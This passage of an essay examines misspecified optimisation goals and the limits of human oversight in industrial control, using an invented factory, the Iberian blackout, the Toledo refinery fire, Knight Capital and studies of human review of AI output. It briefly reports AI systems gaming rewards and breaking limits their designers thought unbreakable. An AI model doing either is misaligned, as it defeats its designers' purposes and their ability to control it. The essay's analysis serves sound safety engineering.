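as large as possible. Here *r*ₖ is the reward at step *k*, and γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count less. With γ at 0.99 and a step of 15 minutes, a cost one week away counts for about a thousandth of its size. Slow wear can disappear from the goal this way even if an engineer remembered to include it.

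The two methods also differ in how soon a change to the goal takes effect. A predictive controller solves its problem again at every step, so when an engineer changes a weight, the new weight applies from the next step. A learned policy was trained with the old weight and needs more training to reflect the new one. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, notes that a learning agent maximises the reward exactly as written and that weights chosen for one building transfer badly to others.

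An AI agent based on a language model can take the manager's sentence as it is. It may well fill gaps that a formula would leave open, because people have written a lot about how furnaces wear out. But it still has to settle how much extra fuel is worth burning to avoid a cold slab, and nobody at the steelworks can look that number up or change it precisely.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in AI research, including systems that satisfied the letter of a task without doing what their designers wanted, and systems that broke limits the designers had thought unbreakable. They conclude that language models have not ended these older problems and that today's large models can make them worse. Anecdotes can't show how common the failures are, and these come from research rather than from factories.

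### A factory with a missing cost

An invented example shows the effect that leaving one thing out of a goal can have. An optimiser chooses a factory's throughput *u* to maximise daily profit in euros, which the engineers have entered as 100*u* − 0.5*u*². The first term is revenue, and the second covers costs that rise faster than output, such as overtime. The slope is 100 − *u*, which is zero when *u* is 100, so the optimiser chooses that throughput and calculates a profit of 5,000 euros.

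Nobody entered the cost of wear on the machines, which is 0.3*u*² a day. True profit is therefore 100*u* − 0.8*u*². Its slope is 100 − 1.6*u*, which is zero at the best throughput, 62.5.

| Throughput | Profit by the formula | True profit | Daily loss against the best | Loss after 30 days | Loss after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5 | 4,297 | 3,125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 4,688 | 3,000 | 125 | 3,750 | 22,500 |
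| 100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,125 | 33,750 | 202,500 |

A single mistake by the optimiser adds 1,125 to the loss each day until somebody notices the wear and corrects the throughput, so the total loss after *T* days is 1,125*T*.

The factory's own figures make the wear harder to notice. A manager who tried the best throughput would see the calculated profit fall from 5,000 to 4,297 and would probably go back to 100. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes the true reward from the proxy reward that the system optimises, and uses the term "reward hacking" for cases where the proxy is far higher than the true reward. At a throughput of 100, the gap is 3,000 a day, which is the cost of the wear.

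A cap of 75 would raise true profit to 3,000, recovering eight-ninths of the loss. The cap doesn't have to be accurate, because the daily loss is 0.8(*u* − 62.5)², which is small for any throughput *u* near the best one.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Science, 1960), Wiener argued that mistakes in a machine's goal become dangerous when the machine is fast. People may be able to understand everything a machine does, he wrote, but they may not understand it until the machine has finished, when their criticism comes too late. An off switch is not enough, because people also have to know when to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles falls over because they can't feel the position of their limbs.

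Wiener added that machines carry out wishes as literally as the magic in old tales. In "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concluded that people who can't step in before the action is complete should make sure they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He gave the industrial example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

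Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program of the kind Wiener discussed, replied in Science that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his answer. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. He argued that the intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

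Commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's, from 1952, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings". But the two men were closer than their exchange suggests, because Samuel agreed with the 1952 paper that the danger in machines was a "material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

At the invented factory, Samuel is right that the mistake was human. The optimiser correctly calculated a throughput of 100 from what the engineers entered. His exception for malfunctions doesn't apply, because nothing malfunctioned. But the factory still loses 1,125 a day, and knowing the cause doesn't reduce that loss.

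Wiener is right about the consequences, but his emphasis on speed fits the factory less well. The manager could lower the throughput on any day of the year, and the loss builds up only because nobody measures the wear. The factory is much more like his ataxia patient than a runaway machine. The same is true of the bottle factory, where the owner had six months to stop production. Wiener also set a very high standard by asking people to be "quite sure" of the purpose. The cap recovers most of the loss even if nobody knows what the wear costs.

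Samuel's distinction between a bad instruction and a malfunction still matters for repairs, but it can be hard to tell which is at fault from a machine's behaviour. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a teaching exercise in which a software agent moves around a grid with pits. When the reward for falling into a pit was +20, heading for the nearest pit was the best policy, and the agent learned it in all ten runs. When the reward was +5, the pit was a poor choice, but a badly trained agent went there anyway. The behaviour looked the same in both cases, and the designers of the exercise at first mistook the training failure for a faulty goal. Engineers at a plant could easily make the opposite mistake and spend weeks retraining a controller whose formula is wrong.

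### Targets met and purposes missed

A serious recent case involved ordinary controllers rather than AI. On 28 April 2025 the electricity grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. Many of Spain's solar and wind plants were running at a fixed power factor, which means they kept a constant ratio between useful power and reactive power. Alternating current carries both. Reactive power does no work but affects the voltage, and a plant that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

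Just after 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Their settings held reactive power at a fixed ratio to output, so they also absorbed less reactive power, as POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains. This pushed up a voltage that was already rising. The plants kept to the ratio when they needed to hold down the voltage instead. Generators then began to disconnect because the voltage was too high, and each disconnection raised it further. The grid lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds.

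The fixed ratio was only one of several causes. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no simple, single cause. According to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026), several conventional generators missed their targets, delivering less than 75% of the required reactive power at critical moments. Grid operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what they were getting, a lack of feedback like that in Wiener's example of healthy muscles without sensation.

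A simulation provides a cleaner test because only the goal changed. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) had a predictive controller and two learning algorithms heat a simulated house in Brussels. The goal was to minimize a formula that added energy use to discomfort multiplied by a weight, and the researchers tried twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. At the lowest weights, the best solution by this formula was not to heat at all. Over two weeks, this produced 2,390 Kelvin-hours of discomfort, an average of about seven degrees outside the comfort band, compared with 59 Kelvin-hours under the house's ordinary controller.

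Liebeskind and colleagues chose such low weights on purpose, to map the trade-off. But they also cite a review of 79 studies of learning systems for heating and cooling, which found 68 reward structures whose weights researchers had chosen by trial. An engineer can't tell from a weight of 0.05 alone that the house will stay cold. The same weight also had different effects in different algorithms. The predictive controller began to heat at a weight somewhere between 0.07 and 0.11, while the learning algorithms began at lower weights. A company that replaces its algorithm but keeps its weights may therefore change its goal without meaning to.

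### Remedies

Engineers can give the wrong weight to costs they know about, and they can miss other costs entirely. Hard limits help with the costs they miss. In the invented factory, where the hidden cost is wear, any cap between 25 and 100 is better than none. A cap of 75 saves 1,000 a day if the wear exists and costs about 313 a day if it doesn't, so it is worth having if the chance of such a hidden cost is above roughly one in four.

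*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes the option of removing a requirement from the reward and enforcing it outside the agent, so that the agent can't trade it for something else. In Google's data centres, a local control system similarly checked the AI's instructions against limits of its own.

An optimiser can break a limit that is called "hard". In the simulated house, both methods implemented the hard comfort limit as a very large weight, because the house had no cooling and sometimes started outside the comfort band. Every controller with this limit still broke it at times. With the limit, the predictive controller used about 7% more energy than with the largest ordinary weight, and the learning algorithms used about 30% more.

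Managers can ask to see the results at several weights before they choose one. When Liebeskind and colleagues raised the weight from 0.375 to 2, the predictive controller used 3% more energy and produced less than half the discomfort. Beyond that point, each further reduction in discomfort took far more energy. A manager can judge this trade-off without understanding the algorithm. But the comparison includes only the effects somebody has listed, so it would not have revealed the wear in the factory.

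Simulation has the same weakness, because engineers who forgot the wear in the formula may well forget it in the simulator. It is much better at exposing bad weights, since an unheated house is obvious in the first run. A staged trial on the real plant includes the forgotten effects, but it reveals them only if it lasts long enough for them to appear and somebody measures them. The 35-day trial at JSR's chemical plant could show a change in steam use, but slow damage might easily have taken longer to appear, which is a good reason for the almost one year of testing that followed.

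*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* proposes a learning system that acts more cautiously when its reward is likely to be wrong. This could help if the factory had rarely run at a throughput of 100. It would probably not help with a cost that is missing from every record, because the system would have no sign of uncertainty.

Regular review limits how long a mistake can last. If the invented factory inspects its machines every 30 days, the omission costs at most 33,750 between inspections, or 3,750 with the cap. Reviewers have to use figures from outside the formula, such as repair bills, because the calculated profit is highest at the wrong throughput. Business Standard reports that at ACG, a Mumbai pharmaceutical company, models prescribe machine settings and operators keep refining the models with the actual results. Operators probably catch poor settings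 quickly this way, but they could still miss a mistake in how a good setting is defined.

Correcting an error can be slow even after a review has found it. ENTSO-E recommended that plants move from a fixed power factor to active voltage control. Eighteen months after the blackout, the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica had enabled 15 GW of renewables for voltage control, according to Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*. That was about 46% of the capacity that could provide it, although Red Eléctrica had enabled 5 GW of the 15 GW in the previous three months.

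### Whose purpose counts

The people affected by a factory don't all want the same thing, although Wiener wrote of the purpose "we" really desire as though they did. If noise from the invented factory costs its neighbours 0.2*u*² a day, a formula that included the noise as well as the wear would put the best throughput at 50 instead of 62.5. The owner would earn 3,000 a day instead of 3,125, while the neighbours' loss would fall from 781 to 500. The neighbours would gain more than twice what the owner gave up. But the owner has no financial reason to include the noise unless a law or a contract requires it. None of the remedies above would change this, because the formula already matches what the owner wants.

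Customers and maintenance crews can disagree in the same way. An urgent order might require a throughput of at least 80 when the maintenance crew has insisted on the cap of 75, and no throughput satisfies both. If the engineers replaced the limits with penalties, the optimiser will break whichever limit carries the smaller penalty, so the engineer who set the penalties will have decided the dispute between sales and maintenance, perhaps years before it arose.

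The weights in published research reflect similar decisions. In *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026), the reward for a simulated building gives comfort a weight of 0.2, and energy and carbon 0.4 each. Somebody had to decide how much discomfort a given saving is worth, although the weights don't mean that carbon matters twice as much as comfort, because each part has its own scale. The reward also counts discomfort as zero whenever the building is unoccupied. That is sensible for an empty office, but if a cleaner works while the system treats the building as empty, the cleaner's discomfort would have no influence on the temperature.

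In the Iberian blackout, the interests of plant owners conflicted with those of everyone else on the grid. pv magazine reports that some renewable plants disconnected too early because their overvoltage protection was set below the regulatory limits. A low threshold protects the owner's equipment, but other people bear most of the harm when the plant disconnects. Each plant had its own settings and the grid operator had separate targets, so no single formula covered both interests.

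Supply chains have the same structure. In its playbook, the World Economic Forum expects future jobs to involve shared decisions across networks of suppliers and partners "that no single organisation owns". If every company in such a network enters its own goal into its own optimiser, there may be nobody with the authority to give more weight to the interests of a worker or neighbour who asks for it.

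## When people have time to intervene

At the hypothetical factory, a week's delay in correcting the throughput cost less than €8,000. An operator whose furnace has a faulty temperature sensor may have 15 minutes to intervene. Wiener's warning that criticism can come too late applies to both cases, and engineers have a way to count the minutes available at the furnace.

### Adding up the minutes

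Process safety time is the time between the start of a fault and the harm it causes if nobody and nothing intervenes. An operator can prevent the harm only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(process) < process safety time

The last term on the left is the delay of the process itself, since a furnace doesn't cool the moment somebody cuts the fuel.

Suppose one of the furnace's sensors begins to read low, and the furnace burns extra fuel that will ruin the slabs after 15 minutes. The operator takes 2 minutes to notice the problem, 5 to trace it to the sensor, 2 to decide what to do and 3 to do it. The furnace takes another 2 minutes to respond, which brings the total to 14 minutes and leaves one to spare.

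An alarm flood, a burst of alarms too fast for an operator to assess each one, easily uses up that minute. If the operator needs ten seconds to check and dismiss each irrelevant alarm, seven of them take 70 seconds.

Even without a flood, the operator has less margin than the average time suggests, because response times vary. If the total time follows a bell curve with an average of 14 minutes and a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the operator will be late about 31% of the time. The average would have to fall to about 12.4 minutes for the operator to be late only one time in ten.

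The machine's speed matters only insofar as it affects how quickly a fault causes harm. If a controller moves a fuel valve every few seconds but the slabs take three hours to overheat, people have plenty of time to intervene. They have almost none if a slow conveyor belt catches someone's sleeve.

Plants with an automatic shutdown have two deadlines, one for the operator and one for the shutdown system. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, describes a process that drifts until an alarm sounds, then until the shutdown system trips, and finally into an unsafe state. Process safety time is the time to the trip plus the time available for the shutdown to work. If a separate sensor trips the furnace after 12 minutes, the operator who needs 14 minutes to intervene is too late to save the day's production, but the shutdown still protects the slabs.

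### What an operator counts for in a risk analysis

Engineers use layer of protection analysis to judge whether a plant has enough safeguards. They take one accident scenario at a time, estimate how often the initiating event occurs, and multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails when the plant needs it. Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, an operator who hears the alarm fails to stop it one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in a hundred. The expected number of accidents is

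0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or one in 10,000 years. The engineers compare this with the risk the company is willing to accept. Without the operator the figure would be 0.001, so the operator earns a credit of a factor of ten.

The multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently of the initiating event and of each other. Suppose half of the dangerous rises begin with a faulty pressure sensor, and the same sensor drives the alarm. In those cases no alarm sounds, so the operator always fails to intervene. The operator's overall chance of failure becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the plant can expect 0.00055 accidents a year, more than five times the engineers' figure.

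The international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries is IEC 61511, and Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the British edition as good practice. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* distinguishes two cases:

- An alarm with an operator's response that reduces risk by a factor of up to 10 is a "low integrity" function, which companies can manage under lighter guidance.
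- If a company claims a factor of more than 10, the alarm function counts as a safety instrumented system, like an automatic shutdown.

Under the lighter guidance, an engineer can therefore claim at best that an operator will fail one time in ten, and only under certain conditions. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, by the engineering firm Petro Solutions, requires independence, an operator who is present whenever the initiating event may occur, and enough time between the alarm and the point of no return. A site with no staff at night does not meet the second condition, and a site whose operator is also supervising the unloading of a tanker may not meet it either.

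A designer might install separate sensors, a dedicated alarm panel and a certified safety controller, and then argue that the better equipment justifies a larger credit. The International Society of Automation, which publishes standards for the industry, reported in its magazine that many designers are uncomfortable with this argument (ISA, 2016). They have good reason to be. If the equipment fails once in a thousand times and the person still fails once in ten, the combination fails 10.09% of the time, and nearly all of that remaining risk comes from the person.

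The Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, argues, however, that many organisations are too reluctant to count on people. Instruments fail too, and a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. This advantage depends on the diagnosis, which is also the longest step at the furnace, so an operator with three minutes will probably have to treat every alarm as genuine.

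The one-in-ten figure is also a standard value that engineers assume in advance for a competent operator with enough time. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* considers how nuisance alarms and alarm floods affect an operator's probability of failure. Floods are a particular problem for the analysis because the event that requires the operator's response often sets off the other alarms too, so the figure is least reliable when the response is needed.

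### Alarm floods and the Toledo refinery

ISA-18.2, a standard for alarm management, recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. A flood usually means more than ten alarms in ten minutes. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that own and operate industrial plants, describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes after a major upset as "hard to cope with". It describes more than 100 as so excessive that the operator will very likely stop using the alarm system.

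The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) applies this guidance to an accident that killed two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, in Ohio on 20 September 2022. Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. that day, a console that one operator normally ran received 3,712 alarms, or about five a minute. From 7 a.m. until the accident, only two ten-minute periods stayed below the flood threshold.

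At 5:41 p.m. an operator in the control room opened a valve to relieve an overfull drum. This sent naphtha, a light, flammable liquid, into a neighbouring unit, which overflowed into a drum meant for fuel gas. The high-level alarm on that drum sounded at 6:10. Over the next seven minutes the console received 55 alarms, and at 6:17 the control room radioed the operators outside, who began to drain the drum by hand. Some of the naphtha reached the ground, and at 6:46 its vapour caught fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board put the damage at about $597 million, including loss of use of the refinery.

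The operators had time to close the valve, which would have stopped the flow. The fire started 36 minutes after the drum's first alarm and more than an hour after the valve opened, but they never completed the diagnosis. The console's most frequent alarm that evening was for high flow from the neighbouring unit into the fuel gas drum, which was a clue to the source. It sounded 22 times in one minute, but the Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve stayed open until nearly 20 minutes after the fire began.

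The monthly figures had shown little sign of trouble. In most months of 2022 the console met the ISA's targets, and on the day before the accident it was in alarm flood for only 0.69% of the time. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out that the 1% target allows about seven hours of flood a month, so a plant can meet it even if one crew spends a whole shift in flood. The board asked the ISA to add targets for single floods. According to the board's follow-up, the refinery has since adopted the EEMUA guidance and now reviews cases where a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

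Better alarm settings would have helped, but probably not enough. Engineers can delay an alarm by a few seconds, or stop it from repeating while a measurement hovers around its limit. Six alarms accounted for 47% of the 765 that the console received between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m. If engineers had silenced all six, the operators would still have received about 54 alarms every ten minutes, five times the flood threshold, and would have lost the alarm with the clue. The outside operators also had no written procedure for a high level in that drum.

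Operators had prevented the same accident once before, in 2019. Naphtha overflowed into the drum by a similar route, and they closed the valve before any reached the furnaces. This is good evidence that people can be a safeguard. But the refinery added no automatic protection against the overflow afterwards and continued to rely on alarms and operators in its risk analyses.

### When recommendations form a queue

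Alarms arrive when something is wrong, but a company that requires people to approve an AI system's proposals gives them steady work even when everything is fine. The company can use queueing theory to calculate how many people it needs.

Suppose a reviewer takes 90 seconds over each recommendation, and so can handle 40 an hour. A system that makes 60 an hour needs 1.5 reviewers. With only one, the backlog grows by 20 every hour. At 30 an hour one reviewer is enough and is busy 75% of the time, but the recommendations still have to wait. In the simplest queue model, with random arrivals at rate λ and randomly varying review times at an average rate μ, the average time from arrival to decision is

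*W* = 1 / (μ − λ)

With μ at 40 and λ at 30, this is a tenth of an hour, or six minutes. The review itself takes 1.5 minutes. The table gives the results for other rates, including the share of recommendations that would miss a 15-minute deadline.

| Recommendations an hour | Reviewer busy | Average time to a decision | Later than 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 3 minutes | 0.7% |
| 30 | 75% | 6 minutes | 8% |
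| 36 | 90% | 15 minutes | 37% |
| 38 | 95% | 30 minutes | 61% |

Even when a reviewer has a quarter of the day free, an increase from 30 recommendations an hour to 36 more than doubles the average time and makes more than a third of the decisions late. If a manager hires a second reviewer and the two share one queue of 60 recommendations an hour, each is as busy as one reviewer with 30, but the average time falls to about 3.4 minutes because a recommendation waits only when both are occupied.

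The model assumes that reviewers keep taking 90 seconds however long the queue gets. People under pressure can also read faster, or stop reading.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change among colleagues whose use did not change at the same time.

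Output per developer did roughly double by April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company's review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
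| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Among pull requests that received comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because more of the work bypassed review with comments.

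It is less clear whether the change did any harm. The share of code changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers who submitted AI-written code were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs afterwards. This may be because human reviewers had caught few serious errors before the change, or because the measures are too coarse to show harm. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

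The study also covers a single company, which had generous AI budgets and many new projects. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the size of its effect on output is uncertain. The review figures are trends over time with no comparison company, but they are still good evidence of what can happen to promised human review when volume triples.

A pull request can wait over a weekend for review, but a recommendation for a furnace may be out of date in 15 minutes. If a human is on the loop, supervising the system without approving each action, the recommendation may take effect before anyone has read it.

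### Two events that outran people

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost control of a system that sent share orders to the stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. That server still had an old, defective program on it, and 212 customer orders set it off. The program kept sending orders to the exchanges without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

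Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. The e-mails gave them a chance to catch the problem before the opening, but nobody had designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit and lagged when volumes were high, and they could not quickly tell where the position was coming from. In terms of the furnace example, they had detected the fault but were still diagnosing it as the losses grew.

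The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute that morning, so they would have passed the limit in about a second. Even a working limit a hundred times higher would have stopped the orders in less than a minute and a half. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

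The Iberian blackout of April 2025 left people even less time. In its statement on the final report by a 49-member expert panel, ENTSO-E (2026) names as factors oscillations, poor voltage control, differences in how voltage was regulated, cuts and disconnections at power plants, and uneven means of stabilising the grid.

In the trade publication Digital Substation's account, grid operators calculated that morning that the system could survive the loss of any single component. Just after 12:32, more than 700 MW of solar generation disconnected in the Badajoz region in a single event, and nearly 1,000 MW more followed across five provinces within two seconds. As the disconnections spread, the peninsula fell out of step with the rest of the European grid. The blackout was complete by 12:33:29.

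No control room could have diagnosed that sequence and stopped it after the large disconnections began. Automatic equipment started to cut off consumers to save the rest of the grid, but the collapse had already gone too far. Automatic responses also need enough time to work, although they need much less than people do.

People made the useful decisions earlier, when they set rules and settings for voltage control, and later, when they restored power. According to Power Peak Digest, the Portuguese transmission grid was back at 00:22 the next morning and the Spanish one at 04:00, after some failed attempts to restart.

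### Ways to gain time or do without it

A plant that fails the time condition can let a machine respond, slow the process down, or have people look at fewer things.

An automatic trip is usually the best response when harm comes quickly and people can define the dangerous condition in advance. The Toledo case strongly supports using one. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that an interlock could have closed the naphtha valve automatically when the level in the neighbouring unit got too high, and it recommended safeguards that do not rely solely on people.

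But a furnace that trips because of a bad sensor loses production, and one plant's shutdown can force others to shut down. The refinery project described in PTQ had to guard against a loss of steam that could have caused a cascade of safety shutdowns. The protective disconnections in Spain spread the disruption in a similar way.

A furnace's alarm should sound well before the trip. An operator who acts quickly enough can then fix the sensor problem and save the production, and if the operator is slow or mistaken, the trip still protects the furnace. The company gets the advantage that the Process Improvement Institute sees in people, but doesn't have to rely on them to protect the furnace.

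Rate limits increase the time available. Suppose the furnace can heat up by 60 °C before the slabs are damaged, and the controllers can raise its temperature by 4 °C a minute. That gives the 15 minutes of the example. If engineers restrict the fuel valve to limit the rise to 2 °C a minute, the operator has 30 minutes, which comfortably covers a total of 14, but the furnace also takes twice as long to warm up after a legitimate stop. After the Toledo accident, the refinery's new owner limited the naphtha valve to 41% open, or about 10,000 barrels a day. The valve could otherwise pass an estimated 30,000, and more than 18,700 had flowed through it on the day of the accident.

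Some systems return to a safe default state when nobody responds or something goes wrong. Google's cooling system, for example, can fall back on conventional rules. Defaults are harder to choose when stopping is dangerous. Keeping a furnace at its old setpoints until someone approves new ones is safe only if the old ones still suit the slabs inside. Knight could have stopped sending orders at any moment, but it would still have owned the shares it had bought by mistake.

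Sampling reduces the reviewer's workload, but it can't replace approval because unchecked mistakes still go through. Suppose a system makes 60 recommendations an hour, 2% of them are bad, and a reviewer checks a random quarter and spots every bad one in that sample. The reviewer is then busy less than 40% of the time and has about a 91% chance of finding at least one bad recommendation in an eight-hour shift, enough to discover that the system has a problem. Over the same shift, however, the system will make nearly ten bad recommendations on average, and about seven will go through unchecked. Sampling is a reasonable way to watch for slow decline in a system whose mistakes are easy to reverse, but it would have been useless at Knight.

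Companies can also require approval only for irreversible actions. If 5% of the 60 recommendations need it, the reviewer gets three an hour and answers each in under two minutes on average. This is the most attractive option that keeps a person in the loop, provided the reviewer pays proper attention to the few requests. Supervisors of reliable machines find that attention hard to sustain.

It is hard to decide which actions should require approval. Opening the naphtha valve at Toledo was reversible, since an operator could have closed it a minute later, but it became dangerous because the valve stayed open. Each of Knight's 4 million trades was too small for any sensible rule to require a manager's signature. Approval by type of action therefore also needs limits on running totals, such as the volume that has flowed into a vessel or the value of the shares in an account.

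### Control in advance

All of these measures require people to decide before they know the details of the case. They set the temperature that trips the furnace, the valve's maximum speed, the state the system returns to and the actions that must wait for a person. He and colleagues similarly advise software companies to decide in advance which changes may go in without human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

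The person who sets a trip has real control, and determines what the furnace will do more reliably than an operator who has to work it out under pressure. Colleagues can also argue about the decision, test it and change it. But people can only plan for situations they have thought of. The team that reviewed the design of the new unit at Toledo in 2016 had no alarms to distract it and years to reconsider. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, it may still have removed an interlock that would have closed the naphtha valve, because nobody had considered that liquid could overflow into the fuel gas drum.

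A limit set in advance also can't take account of what the operator knows on the day, such as a remark from the previous shift that a sensor has read low since its repair. Engineers often let operators override the limit in such cases, as the Toledo refinery did when it automated the draining of the fuel gas drum. Operators can normally open and close the new drain valve themselves, but the system locks them out while the liquid fails to drain. They can still switch on a bypass, which lets them act on what they know but also lets them defeat the protection when they are wrong.

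## When a combined decision can beat both the person and the machine

A bypass like the one at Toledo helps only when operators use it correctly more often than incorrectly, assuming a correct use does as much good as an incorrect one does harm. The same is true wherever a person can override a machine's output, so a person and a machine together can do worse than the machine alone, even when both are good at the job.

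### Errors that two judges share

Suppose an inspector and a camera system each judge whether 1,000 welds are sound. The inspector gets 900 right and the camera 920. What they could gain together depends on how many welds they both get wrong, as these invented figures show:

| | Different blind spots | Similar blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 850 | 890 |
| Only the camera right | 70 | 30 |
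| Only the inspector right | 50 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 70 |
| Most the pair could get right by choosing between them | 970 | 930 |

If the inspector and the camera have similar blind spots, the pair can judge at most ten more welds correctly than the camera alone, and only if somebody settles all 40 disagreements correctly. Their blind spots could easily be similar if the inspector works from the camera's pictures, because neither could then see a flaw below the surface.

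Statisticians measure the overlap with the error correlation, ρ. It is zero when an error by one judge makes an error by the other no more likely, and it rises as they err on the same cases. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates, the share of cases that both get wrong is

*e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

The correlation is about 0.27 for the welds with different blind spots and 0.76 for the others.

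*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared people and machines on a task where their errors do differ. In the study, 145 people and five neural networks sorted distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as bear, boat and oven. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence of two judges at a time. The estimated correlation between the judges' underlying scores was about 0.4 for a person and a network, but about 0.7 for two people or two networks. As a result, a network could be a more useful partner for a person than a second person was, even when the network was less accurate than the second person.

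This worked only when the two members were fairly close in accuracy. If one was much worse, two judges of the better kind did better than a mixed pair. The confidence ratings also mattered. On the most distorted photographs, mixed pairs got 63.6% right when the model combining their judgments used only their answers, and 74.8% when it also used both members' confidence and allowed for the classes that each tended to confuse. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same method to language models. In both cases a formula settles disagreements, whereas in a factory the inspector usually does.

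Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim to prove that above a certain error correlation, no rule based on the answers and confidence of a team's two members can beat the better member. Among the 4,000 pairs they analysed from the photograph data, those below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while those above it gained 0.3, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But their formula for the threshold holds only for judges who do barely better than chance. For two judges who are each 80% accurate, it gives a threshold of 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The data are a good reason to keep the members' errors different, for example by giving the weld inspector an ultrasound probe, but a company can't use the formula to calculate how different they need to be.

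### Real and imagined broken legs

Different errors make a better combined decision possible but don't guarantee it. In the example with different blind spots, the inspector is right and the camera wrong about 50 welds. Perhaps the inspector knows that the shielding gas ran out during the night shift, which can leave pores inside a weld that looks perfect from outside. These 50 welds are the broken-leg cases. The camera is right and the inspector wrong about another 70. All 120 look alike to the inspector at first, because in each case the camera's result contradicts a judgement that seemed correct.

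Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, provide a way to keep count. They give each case three digits, for the person's own judgement, the AI's output and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. They call the resulting combinations reliance patterns. Four of them involve a disagreement:

| Pattern | What happens at the weld |
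|---|---|
| 101 | The inspector rightly overrules the camera |
| 010 | The inspector wrongly overrules the camera |
| 011 | The inspector rightly gives way |
| 100 | The inspector wrongly gives way |

If the final decision always follows the two when they agree, only these four patterns can make the pair's accuracy differ from that of its members. Synergy then requires two things:

- 101 is more common than 010, so that the pair beats the AI.
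- 011 is more common than 100, so that the pair beats the person.

When the AI is more accurate than the person, the condition on 101 and 010 is enough by itself, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person.

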